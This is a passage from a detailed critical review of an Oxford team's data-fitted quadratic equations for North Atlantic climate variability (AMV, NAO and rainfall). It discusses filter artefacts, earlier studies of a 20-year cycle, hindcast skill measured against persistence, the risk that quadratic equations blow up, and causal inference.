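The delayed warming is more doubtful. The filter keeps only swings of 10 to 30 years, so every high is soon followed by a low, even if the original data were random. After ideal filtering of this kind, pure noise has a correlation of −0.66 with itself about seven years later, and a series that drifts like a random walk has a correlation of about −0.6 after eight or nine years. These figures are calculations for an idealized case and do not come from the paper. Even if a positive NAO cooled the sea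 at once and had no later effect, the filtered data would show a warm sea about seven to nine years later.

The same problem affects the maps, because the team calculated them from the filtered NAO index. The team found that the patterns were unlikely to arise by chance, but its test can't distinguish a delayed effect from the filter's echo of an immediate one. The shape of the warm area is better evidence, because an echo would be the original three-band pattern with its signs reversed, whereas Nicoll and colleagues report clear differences between the early and late maps. They also cite several climate-model studies in which a positive NAO strengthens the AMOC and warms the Atlantic years later, and those studies are the main reason the delayed warming is plausible.

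Filtering also reduces the 876 months of training data to about ten independent values, so a correlation between two filtered indices has to exceed about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Have other researchers found the same cycle?

Several studies have found a similar cycle. According to Nicoll and colleagues, Laure Zanna fitted a linear inverse model to North Atlantic sea temperatures in 2012 and found a decaying oscillation with a period of 21.1 years. Zanna also found periods of 13.4 and 36.8 years, which Nicoll and colleagues compare with their own AMV peaks at 15.5 and 35 years. The 2012 study didn't identify a physical cause.

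Zhao, Reichler and colleagues (2017) proposed an explanation for the cycle in *Simultaneous Evolution of Gyre and Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation Anomalies*. They fitted a linear inverse model to 4,000 years of output from a climate model with no changes in greenhouse gases or other outside influences. One of the inverse model's patterns had a period of 19.72 years, and they found nearly the same pattern in each of the four 1,000-year stretches.

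In the simulated ocean, a change in the North Atlantic Current first warms the eastern side of the subpolar gyre. The gyre carries the warm water round to its centre in about ten years. The warmth there alters the currents in a way that cools the eastern side, which begins the second half of the cycle. When Zhao and colleagues removed the influence of the ocean's heat from their linear model, the reversal disappeared and the disturbance faded.

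They found that the AMOC responds to the NAO much like a damped oscillator with random pushes:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \gamma\frac{dx}{dt} + \omega_0^2 x = f$$

Here x is the strength of the circulation and f is the push from the NAO. The constant ω₀ sets the natural period, and γ sets how quickly the swings die away. This equation matched the simulation better than a delayed oscillator like the one Sun and colleagues used.

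The pattern is strongly damped, with a decay time constant of 14.62 years, so each peak is only about a quarter as high as the one before. A single push would produce one clear rebound and then very little. An oscillation this damped doesn't repeat at regular intervals. Zhao and colleagues give a probable range of 15 to 30 years for its period, so the figure of 19.72 years is less precise than it looks.

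Vannitsem and Ghil (2017), in *Evidence of coupling in ocean-atmosphere dynamics over the North Atlantic*, used reanalysis data for 1958 to 2010 to look for shared oscillations in sea temperature, sea level and the large-scale winds. They found one with a period of 25 to 30 years, which accounted for 12% of the combined variation.

Vannitsem and Ghil's record covers only about two such swings, and the result falls below the 95% significance level in standard tests. They then shifted the three series relative to one another by random numbers of years. The shared swing no longer stood out from the background, which they took as evidence that it was real. In a referee's report on the preprint by Nicoll and colleagues, Vannitsem gave the period of the model's slow variations as 20 to 35 years and wrote that they resembled this earlier result.

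| Study | Data | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Zanna | Observed sea temperatures | 21.1 years |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4,000-year climate simulation | 19.72 years (range 15 to 30) |
| Vannitsem and Ghil | 53 years of reanalysis | 25 to 30 years |
| Nicoll and colleagues | Equations fitted to 73 years of reanalysis | 20 years |

The closeness of the figures near 20 years is weaker evidence for a cycle than it seems. A 20-year cycle and a 21.1-year cycle take almost 400 years to drift apart by one full cycle, and no instrumental record of the whole North Atlantic is nearly that long. Older records provide better evidence for a cycle in this range. Vannitsem and Ghil mention a study that found one of 20 to 30 years in 335 years of temperatures from central England, and Nicoll and colleagues cite evidence from ice cores for a cycle of nearly 20 years. In *Decadal predictability of North Atlantic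 sea surface temperature and climate*, Sutton and Allen found a shorter regular period, of 12 to 14 years, in ship measurements of sea temperature. The Oxford model has a similar peak at 13.5 years, but it appears in the NAO and rainfall.

The earlier studies also disagree about the cause. Zhao and colleagues think the cycle is probably an oscillation of the ocean alone and that the atmosphere only excites it. Vannitsem and Ghil argue that the ocean and atmosphere produce it together. The Oxford team's hypothesis follows Zhao and colleagues, but its equations are closer to Vannitsem and Ghil's view, because the NAO in those equations responds to the sea and to rain.

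Another simulation casts doubt on the ocean-only version. *Stochastically-forced multidecadal variability in the North Atlantic* describes an ocean model that researchers drove with 2,000 years of random NAO variations. If the ocean had a natural period, these variations should have brought it out. The AMOC and the subpolar gyre both varied more strongly on longer timescales, but neither had a preferred cycle length. The AMOC at 30°N varied most on timescales longer than 90 years, while the gyre's variations began to grow at timescales of about 15 years. So whether the simulated ocean has a natural 20-year cycle depends on the model.

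Something outside the ocean and atmosphere, such as volcanic eruptions or the Moon's orbit, could also set the rhythm. Large eruptions occurred at Mount Agung in 1963, at El Chichón 19 years later in 1982, and at Pinatubo in 1991. *Disentangling internal and external contributions to Atlantic multidecadal variability*, a study of simulations covering the years 850 to 1849, reports that eruptions cool the Atlantic immediately and that a series of damped swings follows in some of the simulations. The Moon's orbit has an 18.6-year cycle that affects the tides, but researchers would need roughly 270 years of data to distinguish it from a 20-year cycle by length alone. Nicoll and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider eruptions or the Moon.

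### What drives the AMV?

Researchers have argued for much longer about what causes the AMV's main 50-to-70-year swing. The Oxford model barely reproduces that swing, so the team can't use it to settle the argument. But the possible causes (ocean currents, random weather and outside influences) also affect the sea temperatures the team used to fit its equations.

The case for ocean currents rests partly on the direction of heat flow. Heat should pass from the air into the water if the weather warms the sea, and from the water into the air if currents warm it. Observations described by He and colleagues fit the first pattern from year to year and the second over several decades. Climate models with moving oceans reproduce this switch, but models that treat the ocean as a motionless layer of water do not.

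Critics reply that even a weak influence from currents could produce the same switch, so the switch doesn't show that currents are the main cause. But a later study found that the full set of observed features, including the timing, appears only when the calculation includes ocean currents. Some researchers also think the important currents are those of the wind-driven gyre, not the AMOC, although the two are closely connected in the subpolar Atlantic.

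The link between the AMOC and sea temperature may not be constant either. Smeltz (2026), in *North Atlantic’s ‘cold blob’ may contain climate nuance*, describes simulations by Yifei Fan, Laifang Li and colleagues at Penn State. The subpolar sea surface cooled modestly when the AMOC weakened from its strongest state. The cooling roughly tripled when the AMOC weakened from a moderate state, and faded when it was already weak. If the real ocean behaves like this, a delayed warming that depends on the AMOC would also vary in strength, which equations with fixed coefficients can't represent directly.

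The best evidence that random weather produces the AMV comes from the models with a motionless ocean. In 2015 a team led by Amy Clement showed that the AMV in these models is about as persistent as in models with currents. The motionless sea accumulates the effects of random weather, as in the red-noise equation. O'Reilly and colleagues' finding that the AMV follows the accumulated NAO supports this explanation. However, the swings in the motionless-ocean models are too large, which suggests that real currents at least limit them. It is still unclear whether the currents drive the AMV or damp it, and He and colleagues point out that two groups reached opposite answers with the same simple model.

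The source of the 20-year cycle may differ between the northern and southern parts of the AMV region, which a single AMV index combines. Colfescu and Schneider (2020), in *Decomposition of the Atlantic Multidecadal Variability*, used simulations to separate the effects of weather, ocean currents and outside influences. Apart from outside influences, random weather was the key driver in the south, while ocean processes that didn't depend on the weather dominated in the north. Random weather accounted for at most 10% to 20% of the slow variation in the north, and only in isolated parts of the subpolar gyre.

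Outside influences include greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. Industrial pollution around the Atlantic increased for decades after the Second World War, then fell as governments introduced clean-air laws. This rise and fall could have cooled the Atlantic and then let it warm.

To isolate these influences, researchers average many climate simulations that include the same emissions and eruptions. Chance swings differ between simulations and mostly cancel out. Work by He and colleagues shows that the remaining signal closely follows the timing of the observed AMV in recent decades. The signal also matches changes in Sahel rainfall and in the winds that affect hurricanes.

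The simulated signal is much smaller than the observed swing, which weakens this evidence. Some researchers conclude that natural variations within the climate system make up most of the difference, while others think the models respond too weakly to outside influences. The observed pattern of warm and cool water is another problem, because it looks more like the simulated natural variations than the simulated response to emissions.

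Recent studies still disagree. Liang (2026), in *Atlantic Multidecadal variability since 1850 is largely externally forced*, reports that models with stronger natural swings match the timing of the observed AMV less well, and concludes that human activity will very likely be the main driver of future changes. Omrani and Keenlyside (2026), in *A hybrid statistical–dynamical framework for a coupled multidecadal NAO–AMV oscillation*, treat the AMV and the NAO as parts of a joint oscillation. They warn that single-variable indices make it especially hard to separate natural from outside influences.

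In a review led by Chengfei He, researchers conclude that outside influences may be more important than previously thought, but that neither these influences nor natural variations explain all the features of the AMV. Chengfei He had already argued in 2023 that outside influences became dominant after 1950.

That date is a problem for the Oxford study, whose training data begin in 1950. Subtracting the global average from the AMV index removes less of the aerosol effect than of the greenhouse gas effect, because much of the aerosol pollution was around the Atlantic. The equations have no term for aerosols, so the regression may have attributed some of their effect to the NAO or rainfall.

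## Can the equations predict the next decade?

Nicoll and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use the equations to estimate changes over the coming decade, but their paper contains no forecast for years after 2022. They tested the 26-term model with hindcasts, in which researchers start a model from conditions on a past date, run it forward without later data, and compare the result with the records.

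The model scored highly on the AMV. But in the first year of the hindcasts, it did not significantly outperform a persistence forecast on any of the three indices. A persistence forecast assumes that the present state will continue. The team reports some skill at longer ranges but gives no figures comparing the model with persistence there.

### How the team scored the hindcasts

The team started a ten-year run every six months from the observed monthly values of the three indices. It made 126 runs in the fitting period, starting between 1950 and 2012, and 60 in the test period. The 60 test runs must have started between 1900 and 1929 for the last to finish before 1940, when the validation decade began. (A chart caption extends the test period to 1949, but the number of runs fits 1939.)

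For each run, the team averaged the predicted values over one or more years, such as years 2 to 8, and averaged the records over the same dates. It then calculated the correlation between the predicted and observed averages across all the runs. Averaging over more years removes more of the short-term weather, which can make a slow signal easier to predict. A decade contains 55 possible ranges of years, so the team calculated 55 correlations for each index in each period.

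These are the scores for the first year:

| Index | Correlation, fitting years | Correlation, test years | Explained variance, fitting years | Explained variance, test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMV | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| NAO | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.48 |
| Rainfall | 0.11 | 0.70 | −6.62 | 0.40 |

The paper is unclear about when the first year begins. In its example, years 2 to 8 of a run that starts in January 1950 cover January 1952 to December 1958, which would make 1951 the first year. But that run ends in January 1960, so it contains ten full years only if the first year is 1950.

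Correlation measures whether the predicted and observed values rise and fall together, regardless of how large the swings are. Explained variance also takes account of their size. The paper doesn't give a formula, but the usual one is:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the observed values}}$$

A perfect forecast has an explained variance of 1. Forecasting the long-term average every time gives 0, so a negative value means that the model's errors were larger than the errors from forecasting the average. A forecast can have a negative explained variance and still have a high correlation with the observations. If the observed values are −1, 0 and 1 and the forecasts are −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is 1 but the explained variance is −3.

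In the test years, the NAO forecasts tended to move in the right direction, but their typical error was about 22% larger than if the team had predicted an average NAO every time. For rainfall in the fitting years, the typical error was almost 2.8 times that of a constant forecast, and the correlation was close to zero.

The team found significant correlations for the AMV up to a decade ahead, with higher scores in the test years. For the NAO, the correlations were significant up to three years ahead when the team averaged the forecasts over three years.

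### Why did rainfall score better in the test years?

The model scored higher on rainfall in the test years than in the years used to fit it, although models usually do better on the data used to fit them. A persistence forecast, which assumes that rainfall stays at its starting level, had similar correlations to the model's in both periods. This suggests that rainfall tended to stay near its starting level in the test years but not in the fitting years, and that the difference in scores comes more from the rainfall records than from the equations.

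The change of dataset may be partly responsible. ERA20C includes only surface observations, so its rainfall may follow the slowly changing sea temperature more closely than ERA5's does. The number of ship reports also changed greatly between 1900 and 1939. If this made the calculated rainfall drift, any forecast that began at the current level would score well. But the two datasets agree closely on monthly rainfall after 1950, so the dataset may not be the main reason. The team could test this by repeating the hindcasts for 1950 to 2010 with ERA20C, which also covers those years.

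The starting values may also be a problem. The team fitted the equations to twelve-month averages but started each run from a single month's values, which vary much more. If the forecasts had no constant error, the rainfall scores for the fitting years imply that the forecasts varied about 2.7 times as much as the observed yearly averages. Single months would vary about 3.5 times as much as yearly averages if each month were independent of the last, and somewhat less if neighbouring months were related. The model may therefore have carried one month's unusual weather through the year. But the team describes starting the test runs the same way, so noisy starting values alone can't explain the difference between the periods.

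Nicoll and colleagues attribute the model's success with rainfall to the ocean, because rainfall follows the slow swings in sea temperature. They describe the model as "particularly good" at predicting rainfall in both periods, with noticeable improvements at longer lead times. The first-year correlation is 0.11, so that description must rest on the later years of the runs. Forecasts don't usually improve at longer lead times, but this could happen if the noise from the starting month fades and the model's rainfall begins to follow its sea temperature.

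### Do the equations beat persistence?

In January 2026, an anonymous referee of the preprint by Nicoll and colleagues asked for "a few concrete numbers" and suggested a benchmark such as persistence or a linear inverse model. The team then added the first-year scores and the comparison with persistence. It added the explained variances because Stéphane Vannitsem asked how much of the observed variation the equations account for.

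The model did not differ significantly from persistence for any index in either period. The team concludes that, at this range, the model provides little information "beyond the memory of the initial state". The test could have missed a modest advantage, especially for the NAO and rainfall, because its runs started in only 30 different years.

The result is unsurprising, because the values the model predicts often change little in a year. If the AMV starts at +1 and the other indices at zero, the published equations give an AMV of about 1.01, an NAO of −0.01 and a rainfall index of 0.13 a year later. A persistence forecast would give 1, 0 and 0.

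The NAO's correlation of just over 0.5 is surprisingly high for an index that can change sign within weeks. Overlap between the starting values and the forecast year may have raised it. If the first year includes the starting month, even an index with no correlation between months would score about 0.29, because that month is part of the yearly average. If the team instead started from twelve-month averages centred on the start date, half of each starting value would come from the forecast year, and the same index would score 0.5. The paper describes the starting values as monthly means, which implies the smaller overlap, but the published code should show which were used. Either overlap would also raise the score of a persistence forecast.

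Nicoll and colleagues argue that matching persistence in the first year doesn't rule out skill further ahead. The model's main swings take about 20 years or longer, and the hindcasts last only ten. This is a good defence of the first-year result, but ten years is long enough for a 20-year cycle to show a clear advantage over persistence. The table shows how strongly a regular cycle correlates with its own earlier values, which is the score that a persistence forecast would get:

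| Years ahead | 20-year cycle | 60-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.50 |

A 20-year cycle reaches its opposite phase after ten years, so a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would get it exactly wrong. If the equations capture a real 20-year cycle, their advantage over persistence should be greatest towards the end of the hindcasts. The team already had the runs needed to check this. The AMV's main swing, however, lasts about 60 years, and persistence would still predict a swing that long fairly well a decade ahead. A significant correlation at ten years therefore doesn't show that the equations do better than persistence.

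Liu, Wang and Kwon (2023) made this kind of comparison over much longer periods. They trained neural networks on climate-model output, and the networks outperformed persistence at predicting extreme states of North Atlantic sea temperature up to 25 years ahead. Because the networks were predicting extremes, their results can't be compared directly with the Oxford scores.

The Oxford team says that at longer leads, "correctly initialising an ensemble" of forecasts greatly improves the model's performance and beats persistence, but the comparison is "not shown here". An ensemble is a set of runs from slightly different starting points, and forecasters usually average the results. Averaging suits a chaotic model because many of the differences between runs cancel out. Better starting values could also reduce the problem of noisy months. But readers can't judge the claim without knowing how the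 team chose the starting points, which indices improved and whether the result holds in the test years.

Averaging also makes the predicted swings smaller, which can reduce the squared error even if the equations contain no useful information about the future. If the team scores the ensemble by squared error, a fair comparison would also shrink the persistence forecast towards the long-term average. Correlation would be less affected, because it doesn't change when every forecast for a given lead is shrunk by the same factor.

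In the announcement, MacLeod says the equations have "skill" at forecasting AMV and rainfall statistics from several years to a decade ahead, but doesn't mention persistence. Forecasters often use "skill" to mean an improvement over a simple benchmark. In the Oxford paper, significant skill means a correlation significantly above zero, which a persistence forecast can also achieve.

The paper also overstates the evidence in concluding that the hindcasts demonstrate a "crucial role" for processes such as the heat released by rain. The team hasn't repeated the hindcasts without the rainfall terms, and it leaves experiments that suppress individual terms to future work.

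The announcement and the paper both raise the possibility of predicting rainfall trends over Europe and North America. The equations produce only one rainfall figure, for a box that is mostly ocean. A forecast for either continent would need another step to convert the three indices into local rainfall, and the team hasn't tested such a step.

### How independent are the test years?

The test has 60 starting dates, but its runs overlap heavily. A run that begins in January 1910 shares nine and a half of its ten years with the next one. The period from 1900 to 1939 contains only four separate decades, which is very little evidence for a claim about ten-year forecasts.

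The problem is worse because the AMV changes slowly. If each yearly value had a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, in both the forecasts and the records, then by a standard formula 30 years would provide about as much information about the correlation between forecasts and records as three independent values. The North Atlantic also changed from a cool phase to a warm one in the 1920s. A forecast based on the current phase continuing would have been wrong only around that change, so it could score well even if it reflected little about what caused the change.

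Nicoll and colleagues allowed for overlap when they tested whether each correlation was significant. They resampled the forecasts and records in blocks, which keeps neighbouring dates together, and looked only for correlations above zero. However, they tested 330 correlations across the three indices and two periods, so about 16 would pass their 5% threshold by chance if the model had no skill. Many of the ranges share most of their years, so chance successes would tend to cluster and could look like a consistent pattern.

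MacLeod says the test records, from 1900 to 1939, "played no part in building" the equations. The team didn't use them to set the coefficients, but it judged whether its models were realistic by comparing them with observed spectra for 1900 to 2022. About a third of the months in those spectra come from the test period. This overlap probably had little effect on the scores, because the team was looking for a broad spectrum instead of spikes, and every model with at least 21 terms passed. The small number of separate decades is a more serious limitation.

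### How do full climate models compare?

To make a decadal forecast, climate centres start a full climate model from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere, run it many times with slightly different starting conditions, and average the runs. These systems already forecast the North Atlantic well. *A multi-model analysis of the decadal prediction skill for the North Atlantic* (Carmo-Costa, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) examines eight current models and describes the region as highly predictable for ocean heat content, the heat stored in the water. The Oxford model's success with the AMV is therefore not a new capability. The team hasn't compared its model with these systems on the same index and years, so it is unknown which predicts the AMV better.

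The NAO is harder to predict. *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, a study led by Doug Smith of the Oxford team, predicted average winter conditions over years 2 to 9 using 169 hindcasts from 14 forecasting systems for each start date. The individual runs disagreed, and the raw forecasts were poor. But when the researchers averaged the runs and corrected the result, they found that decadal changes in North Atlantic winters were highly predictable.

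The correction was necessary because the models contain the right signal but make it far too weak. In each run, the predictable part of the NAO is mixed with random weather, which mostly cancels out when the runs are averaged. The remaining noise falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 100 runs reduces it to a tenth. If a model's signal is ten times too weak, researchers need 100 times as many runs to see it as clearly. The weak signal leads to what is called the signal-to-noise paradox, in which the average forecast can predict the real atmosphere better than it predicts the model's own individual runs.

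To correct the forecasts, the researchers first enlarged the swings in the average NAO forecast to match the size of the predictable swings in the observations. They then kept only the runs whose NAO was close to the enlarged forecast and used those to predict other conditions. This greatly improved predictions of winters in Europe and eastern North America, and also improved predictions of the AMV. They took the AMV result as a sign that the AMV is not the only thing driving the NAO.

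The signal-to-noise problem is a good reason to try equations fitted to records, which don't inherit a weak signal from a climate model. But so far the Oxford model's NAO forecasts have shown significant skill only up to about three years ahead. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's, because the Oxford team used all months of the year and the earlier study used only winters.

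The Oxford equations also leave out influences that full climate models include, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanic eruptions. Very large sets of model runs that don't start from observed conditions can predict the NAO about as well as some that do, which suggests that these influences provide much of the predictability.

That omission could matter more in future decades. After allowing for the signal-to-noise paradox, Smith and colleagues conclude that high greenhouse gas emissions would raise the multi-decadal NAO to unprecedented levels and probably increase flooding and storm damage. An equation that depends only on the present AMV, NAO and rainfall can't predict a change caused by future emissions.

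### Is rainfall easier to predict when the Atlantic is warm?

Forecasts can be more reliable from some starting conditions than from others. *A Regimes‐Based Approach to Identifying Seasonal State‐Dependent Prediction Skill* describes a search for sea temperature patterns that make the air circulation over the North Atlantic easier to predict seven to eight weeks ahead. If something similar applies over decades, forecasters could say in advance which forecasts are more reliable.

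In their conference abstract, Nicoll and colleagues based the finding that rainfall is more predictable when the AMV is positive on a quantity called the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly a small error grows:

$$g = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta(0)}$$

Here δ(0) is the size of the error at the start, δ(t) is its size after time t, and g is the average growth rate. If an error doubles in a decade, g is 0.69 per decade, and if it halves, g is −0.69 per decade.

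The team then examined hindcasts from several full decadal forecasting systems and found "comparable state-dependent predictability of precipitation". This is encouraging because those systems calculate rainfall from physical rules rather than from the Oxford equations. But the abstract gives no figures, and it isn't clear how far the team checked the result against observed rainfall. Rainfall could be more predictable in warm phases in all the full models but not in the real Atlantic. In October, MacLeod reported that the team was still using the equations to study predictability in the region.

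The published hindcasts don't obviously fit the finding. Most of the test runs started in the cool phase before the mid-1920s, yet rainfall forecasts scored much better in those years than in the fitting period, which included long warm phases. The change of dataset could be hiding the effect. The team could check this without mixing the two datasets by splitting the 126 fitting-period runs into warm and cool starts and scoring each group's rainfall forecasts separately.

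## How far can equations fitted to a short record be trusted?

The Oxford equations could match past records well and still mislead anyone who used them to explain the North Atlantic or predict its distant future. They leave out random weather, and nothing in the fitting stops their values from growing without limit. They describe how the three indices moved together, which may differ from what would happen if an outside influence changed one of them. They also rest on the assumption that the Atlantic works the same way in every decade.

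### Random weather and the linear inverse model

A linear inverse model (LIM) splits every change into a predictable part and a random part:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

Here **x** is the list of indices and **L** is a table of fixed numbers, one for the effect of each index on each rate of change. The equation has no squares or products of the indices. The noise is a series of random pushes, and researchers estimate their typical size from the changes that **L** does not explain.

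If the Atlantic keeps, on average, 80% of any unusual warmth from one year to the next, a LIM starting from an AMV of +1 would forecast 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two and 0.11 after ten. The random pushes would need a typical size of 0.6 a year to keep the index varying as much as it does in the records. With several indices, **L** can also produce oscillations that fade over time. The LIMs that Zanna and Zhao's team fitted produced their cycles this way, so a cycle of about 20 years doesn't require squares or products.

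Both referees of the preprint by Nicoll and colleagues suggested comparing the model with a LIM. The anonymous referee wanted a benchmark for the forecasts, and Stéphane Vannitsem wanted to know whether the nonlinear terms (the squares and products) improved them. A LIM for the same three indices needs 15 numbers, nine for **L** and six to describe the noise, while the Oxford model has 26 coefficients. If the LIM's forecasts were as good, the nonlinear terms would have no demonstrated value for prediction.

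Comparison with a linear inverse model (LIM) is a demanding test. Falasca reports in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) that LIMs have predicted sea temperature about as well as full climate models. A LIM's forecasts also move towards the average as the starting values become less informative, which keeps the errors small. A single run of the Oxford model keeps fluctuating at full amplitude, so a fair comparison would average many runs. The team has left the comparison for later work.

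A rough calculation suggests that the equations leave most of the monthly change in the NAO unexplained, even after the twelve-month averaging, as the anonymous referee suspected. Each month, the smoothed index changes by a twelfth of the difference between two months a year apart, so a typical change is about 0.12 if those months are unrelated. The published equation gives a typical rate of only 0.03 a month when each index is either +1 or −1. It would then account for about 6% of the variance in the monthly changes, or 12% if the team measured each rate over two months instead of one. The share would be lower if the team rescaled the indices after smoothing.

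A small share can still matter, because a weak but steady influence adds up over decades. The random changes mostly cancel, since each month enters the average and leaves it a year later. The anonymous referee took the model's apparent success as a sign that the unexplained part is unimportant for the slow swings. But the regression had to pick out a weak influence from much larger random changes, so the coefficients are probably uncertain. Nicoll and colleagues show how much each coefficient varies across their 344 models, but that spread partly reflects the different values of λ, so it isn't a margin of error for the chosen 26.

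### Can quadratic equations run away?

Equations with squares can be unstable. Take this one:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + x^2$$

If x starts at 0.5, it shrinks towards zero, however long the run. If x starts at 2, it grows faster and faster and reaches infinity after 0.69 units of time, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. If random pushes are added, a run that starts at 0.5 will sooner or later get a push that takes it past 1, and then it can blow up too.

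In *Fundamental limitations of ad hoc linear and quadratic multi-level regression models* (2012), Andrew Majda and Yuan Yuan proved that this is a general danger. Their theorems show that quadratic models for a single main variable, with extra equations for the unexplained part, can blow up and can have physically impossible long-run statistics. Simpler regressions with a cubic term that damps large values did well on the same test problems. The Oxford team's list of candidate terms had no cubes.

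The theorems don't directly cover three linked equations without noise, but some of the Oxford team's models with 13 terms or fewer did blow up.

One remedy comes from the physics of fluids, where squares and products of variables often move energy between parts of the flow without creating any. In Lorenz's convection model, for example, the equation for y contains −xz and the equation for z contains +xy. The energy here is half the sum of the squared variables, so each term's contribution to the energy's rate of change is the term multiplied by the variable whose equation it appears in. These two contributions, −xyz and +xyz, cancel. Majda and John Harlim made this kind of cancellation a requirement in regression in *Physics constrained nonlinear regression models for time series*.

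*Data-driven non-Markovian closure models* (2014) points out that, under this rule, the equation for a variable cannot contain that variable's square. The Oxford model breaks the rule twice, with +0.67A² in the AMV equation and +0.12P² in the rainfall equation. Changing the units of the indices wouldn't fix this. Some of the other terms come closer to obeying the rule. The −2.07NP term in the AMV equation and the +2.08AP term in the NAO equation almost cancel in the energy sum, leaving mainly a small contribution from the +0.34AN term in the rainfall equation.

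Kaptanoglu, Callaham and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics*, added the energy rule to SINDy and called the result "trapping SINDy". They used a theorem by Schlegel and Noack, which says that if a model obeys this rule and loses energy whenever it is far enough from some central state, there is a sphere around that state that every run enters and never leaves. Trapping SINDy searches for equations that fit the data and have such a sphere.

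Kaptanoglu and colleagues also recommend the theorem as a routine check on models that researchers have already fitted. It can't guarantee that the Oxford model is stable, because the model breaks the energy rule. *Local stability guarantees for data-driven quadratically nonlinear models* (Peng, Kaptanoglu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to models that break the rule slightly. However, its guarantee covers only runs that start within a certain distance of the centre, and a coefficient of 0.67 is not a slight departure from the rule.

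For three variables, the energy rule imposes ten conditions, which would cut the number of coefficients to estimate from 30 to 20, a useful reduction when the record is short. But the AMV, the NAO and rainfall are not parts of a single flow, and the sum of their squares is not a physical energy, so the rule could exclude real influences. Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, argue that the rule is still useful in such cases because it stops the nonlinear part of a model from driving its own growth. They applied it to tropical climate, starting with a LIM and then adding nonlinear corrections and noise.

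The Oxford team's evidence of stability is a 50,000-year simulation of the 26-term model, which started from one random state and stayed within bounds. This is good evidence that the model can run for a very long time without blowing up, but it doesn't show what would happen from a more extreme start or with random pushes.

The published coefficients appear to keep most large disturbances from growing without limit. When the indices are far from zero, the squares and products outweigh the other terms and seem to push these disturbances towards a state with a very warm Atlantic, a strongly positive NAO and heavy rain. In that state the squares and products nearly cancel, and the single-variable terms pull the model back. But raising the coefficient of A² in the AMV equation only from 0.67 to 0.75 would be enough to make disturbances beyond a certain size grow without limit. These results are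 calculated from the equations and do not appear in the paper. The team could check them by starting runs from many extreme states, and should probably do so before adding noise.

### Why a good fit can get cause and effect wrong

A falling barometer predicts storms well, so a regression of storms on barometer readings would give the barometer a large coefficient, even though moving its needle can't start a storm. Rainfall in the Oxford equations could likewise be a predictor rather than a cause if it is mainly a sign of storminess. The team accepts that the equations can't settle this.

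Falasca studied the problem using an artificial climate with three variables and known equations. Falasca simulated ten million time steps, trained neural networks on the results and then gave both the simulated climate and the networks a small push. Networks trained on all three variables reproduced both the system's normal behaviour and its response to the push.

Falasca then made one variable much slower than the other two and trained new networks on the slow variable alone. A network with random noise of constant size didn't match the normal spread of values well. When the size of the noise depended on the state of the system, the spread matched closely, but the response to a push still faded too slowly. The two hidden variables were still affecting the slow one, and the network couldn't represent them properly. A model can therefore have realistic statistics and still respond wrongly,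 so the Oxford model's realistic spectrum is weak evidence that it would respond correctly to a change in rainfall.

The same thing has happened with real weather data. Falasca describes an experiment in which researchers warmed patches of the sea surface in ACE2, a neural network trained on ERA5, and measured the effect on the planet's energy balance. The network's responses were quantitatively wrong. Later work has shown that researchers can fix the problem in particular cases.

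One of Falasca's results supports the Oxford team's use of twelve-month averages. Averaging the slow variable over ten time steps reduced the influence of the hidden variables, and the network with state-dependent noise then responded much more accurately. The team's averaging may have helped in a similar way. But Falasca had far more data and kept the random part. In a second study, Falasca filtered out the slow swings because even 600 years of climate-model output contained too few of them, whereas the Oxford team studied such swings with 73 years of data.

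Falasca and Zanna suggest a way to check a model's responses when nobody can experiment on the real system. They use the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates a system's response to a small push to its ordinary fluctuations. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, the relation is:

$$\mathbf{R}(t) = \mathbf{C}(t)\,\mathbf{C}(0)^{-1}$$

**R**(t) is the average response a time t after a push, and **C**(t) measures how strongly present values vary with those a time t later. For a single variable, R is its correlation with its own earlier values. If the AMV has a correlation of 0.8 with its value a year before, a push of 0.1 should leave it 0.08 higher a year later.

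Falasca and Zanna compared their tropical model's responses over twelve months with estimates from records. The basic model reproduced the general pattern of the responses, and adding noise that depended on earlier conditions made their sizes much more accurate. The Oxford team could run the same check by slightly changing one index in its equations and comparing the result with an estimate from the records. The check would cover only the variables in the model, so an outside influence, such as the tropical Pacific, could cause the same error in both the equations and the estimate.

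The anonymous referee proposed another kind of experiment, in which the team would remove terms from the equations or make an influence run in only one direction. To test the proposed link through rain, for instance, the team could delete the AP and NP terms from the AMV and NAO equations and see whether the 20-year peak remains. To make the sea respond to the air but not the reverse, it could delete every term through which the AMV affects the NAO and keep those through which the NAO affects the AMV.

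These experiments could easily mislead unless the team first adds random noise to represent weather. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos in two smooth equations with fixed coefficients and no outside input. If rainfall no longer affected the AMV and the NAO, their equations would form such a pair, and their irregular swings would stop whatever rain does in the real Atlantic. The two indices would settle to constant values, repeat in a cycle or grow without limit. If the team added noise to the model both with and without rainfall's influence, it could see how much rainfall contributes to the swings beyond making chaos possible. The result would still describe only the model, and the team would need other evidence that the real ocean and atmosphere work the same way.

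### Can the same equations work in a changing climate?

The 26 coefficients are constants, so the equations describe the same relationships between the indices in 1905 as in 2022. The equations omit outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, which can alter the indices directly and also change how the indices affect one another.

There is good evidence that outside influences affect the NAO directly. Smith and colleagues found that climate models disagree about the future NAO partly because they start with different errors in atmospheric water vapour. They used the relationship between these errors and the models' simulated NAO to estimate how the real NAO responds, a technique called an emergent constraint. They concluded that volcanic eruptions and greenhouse gases both affect it substantially.

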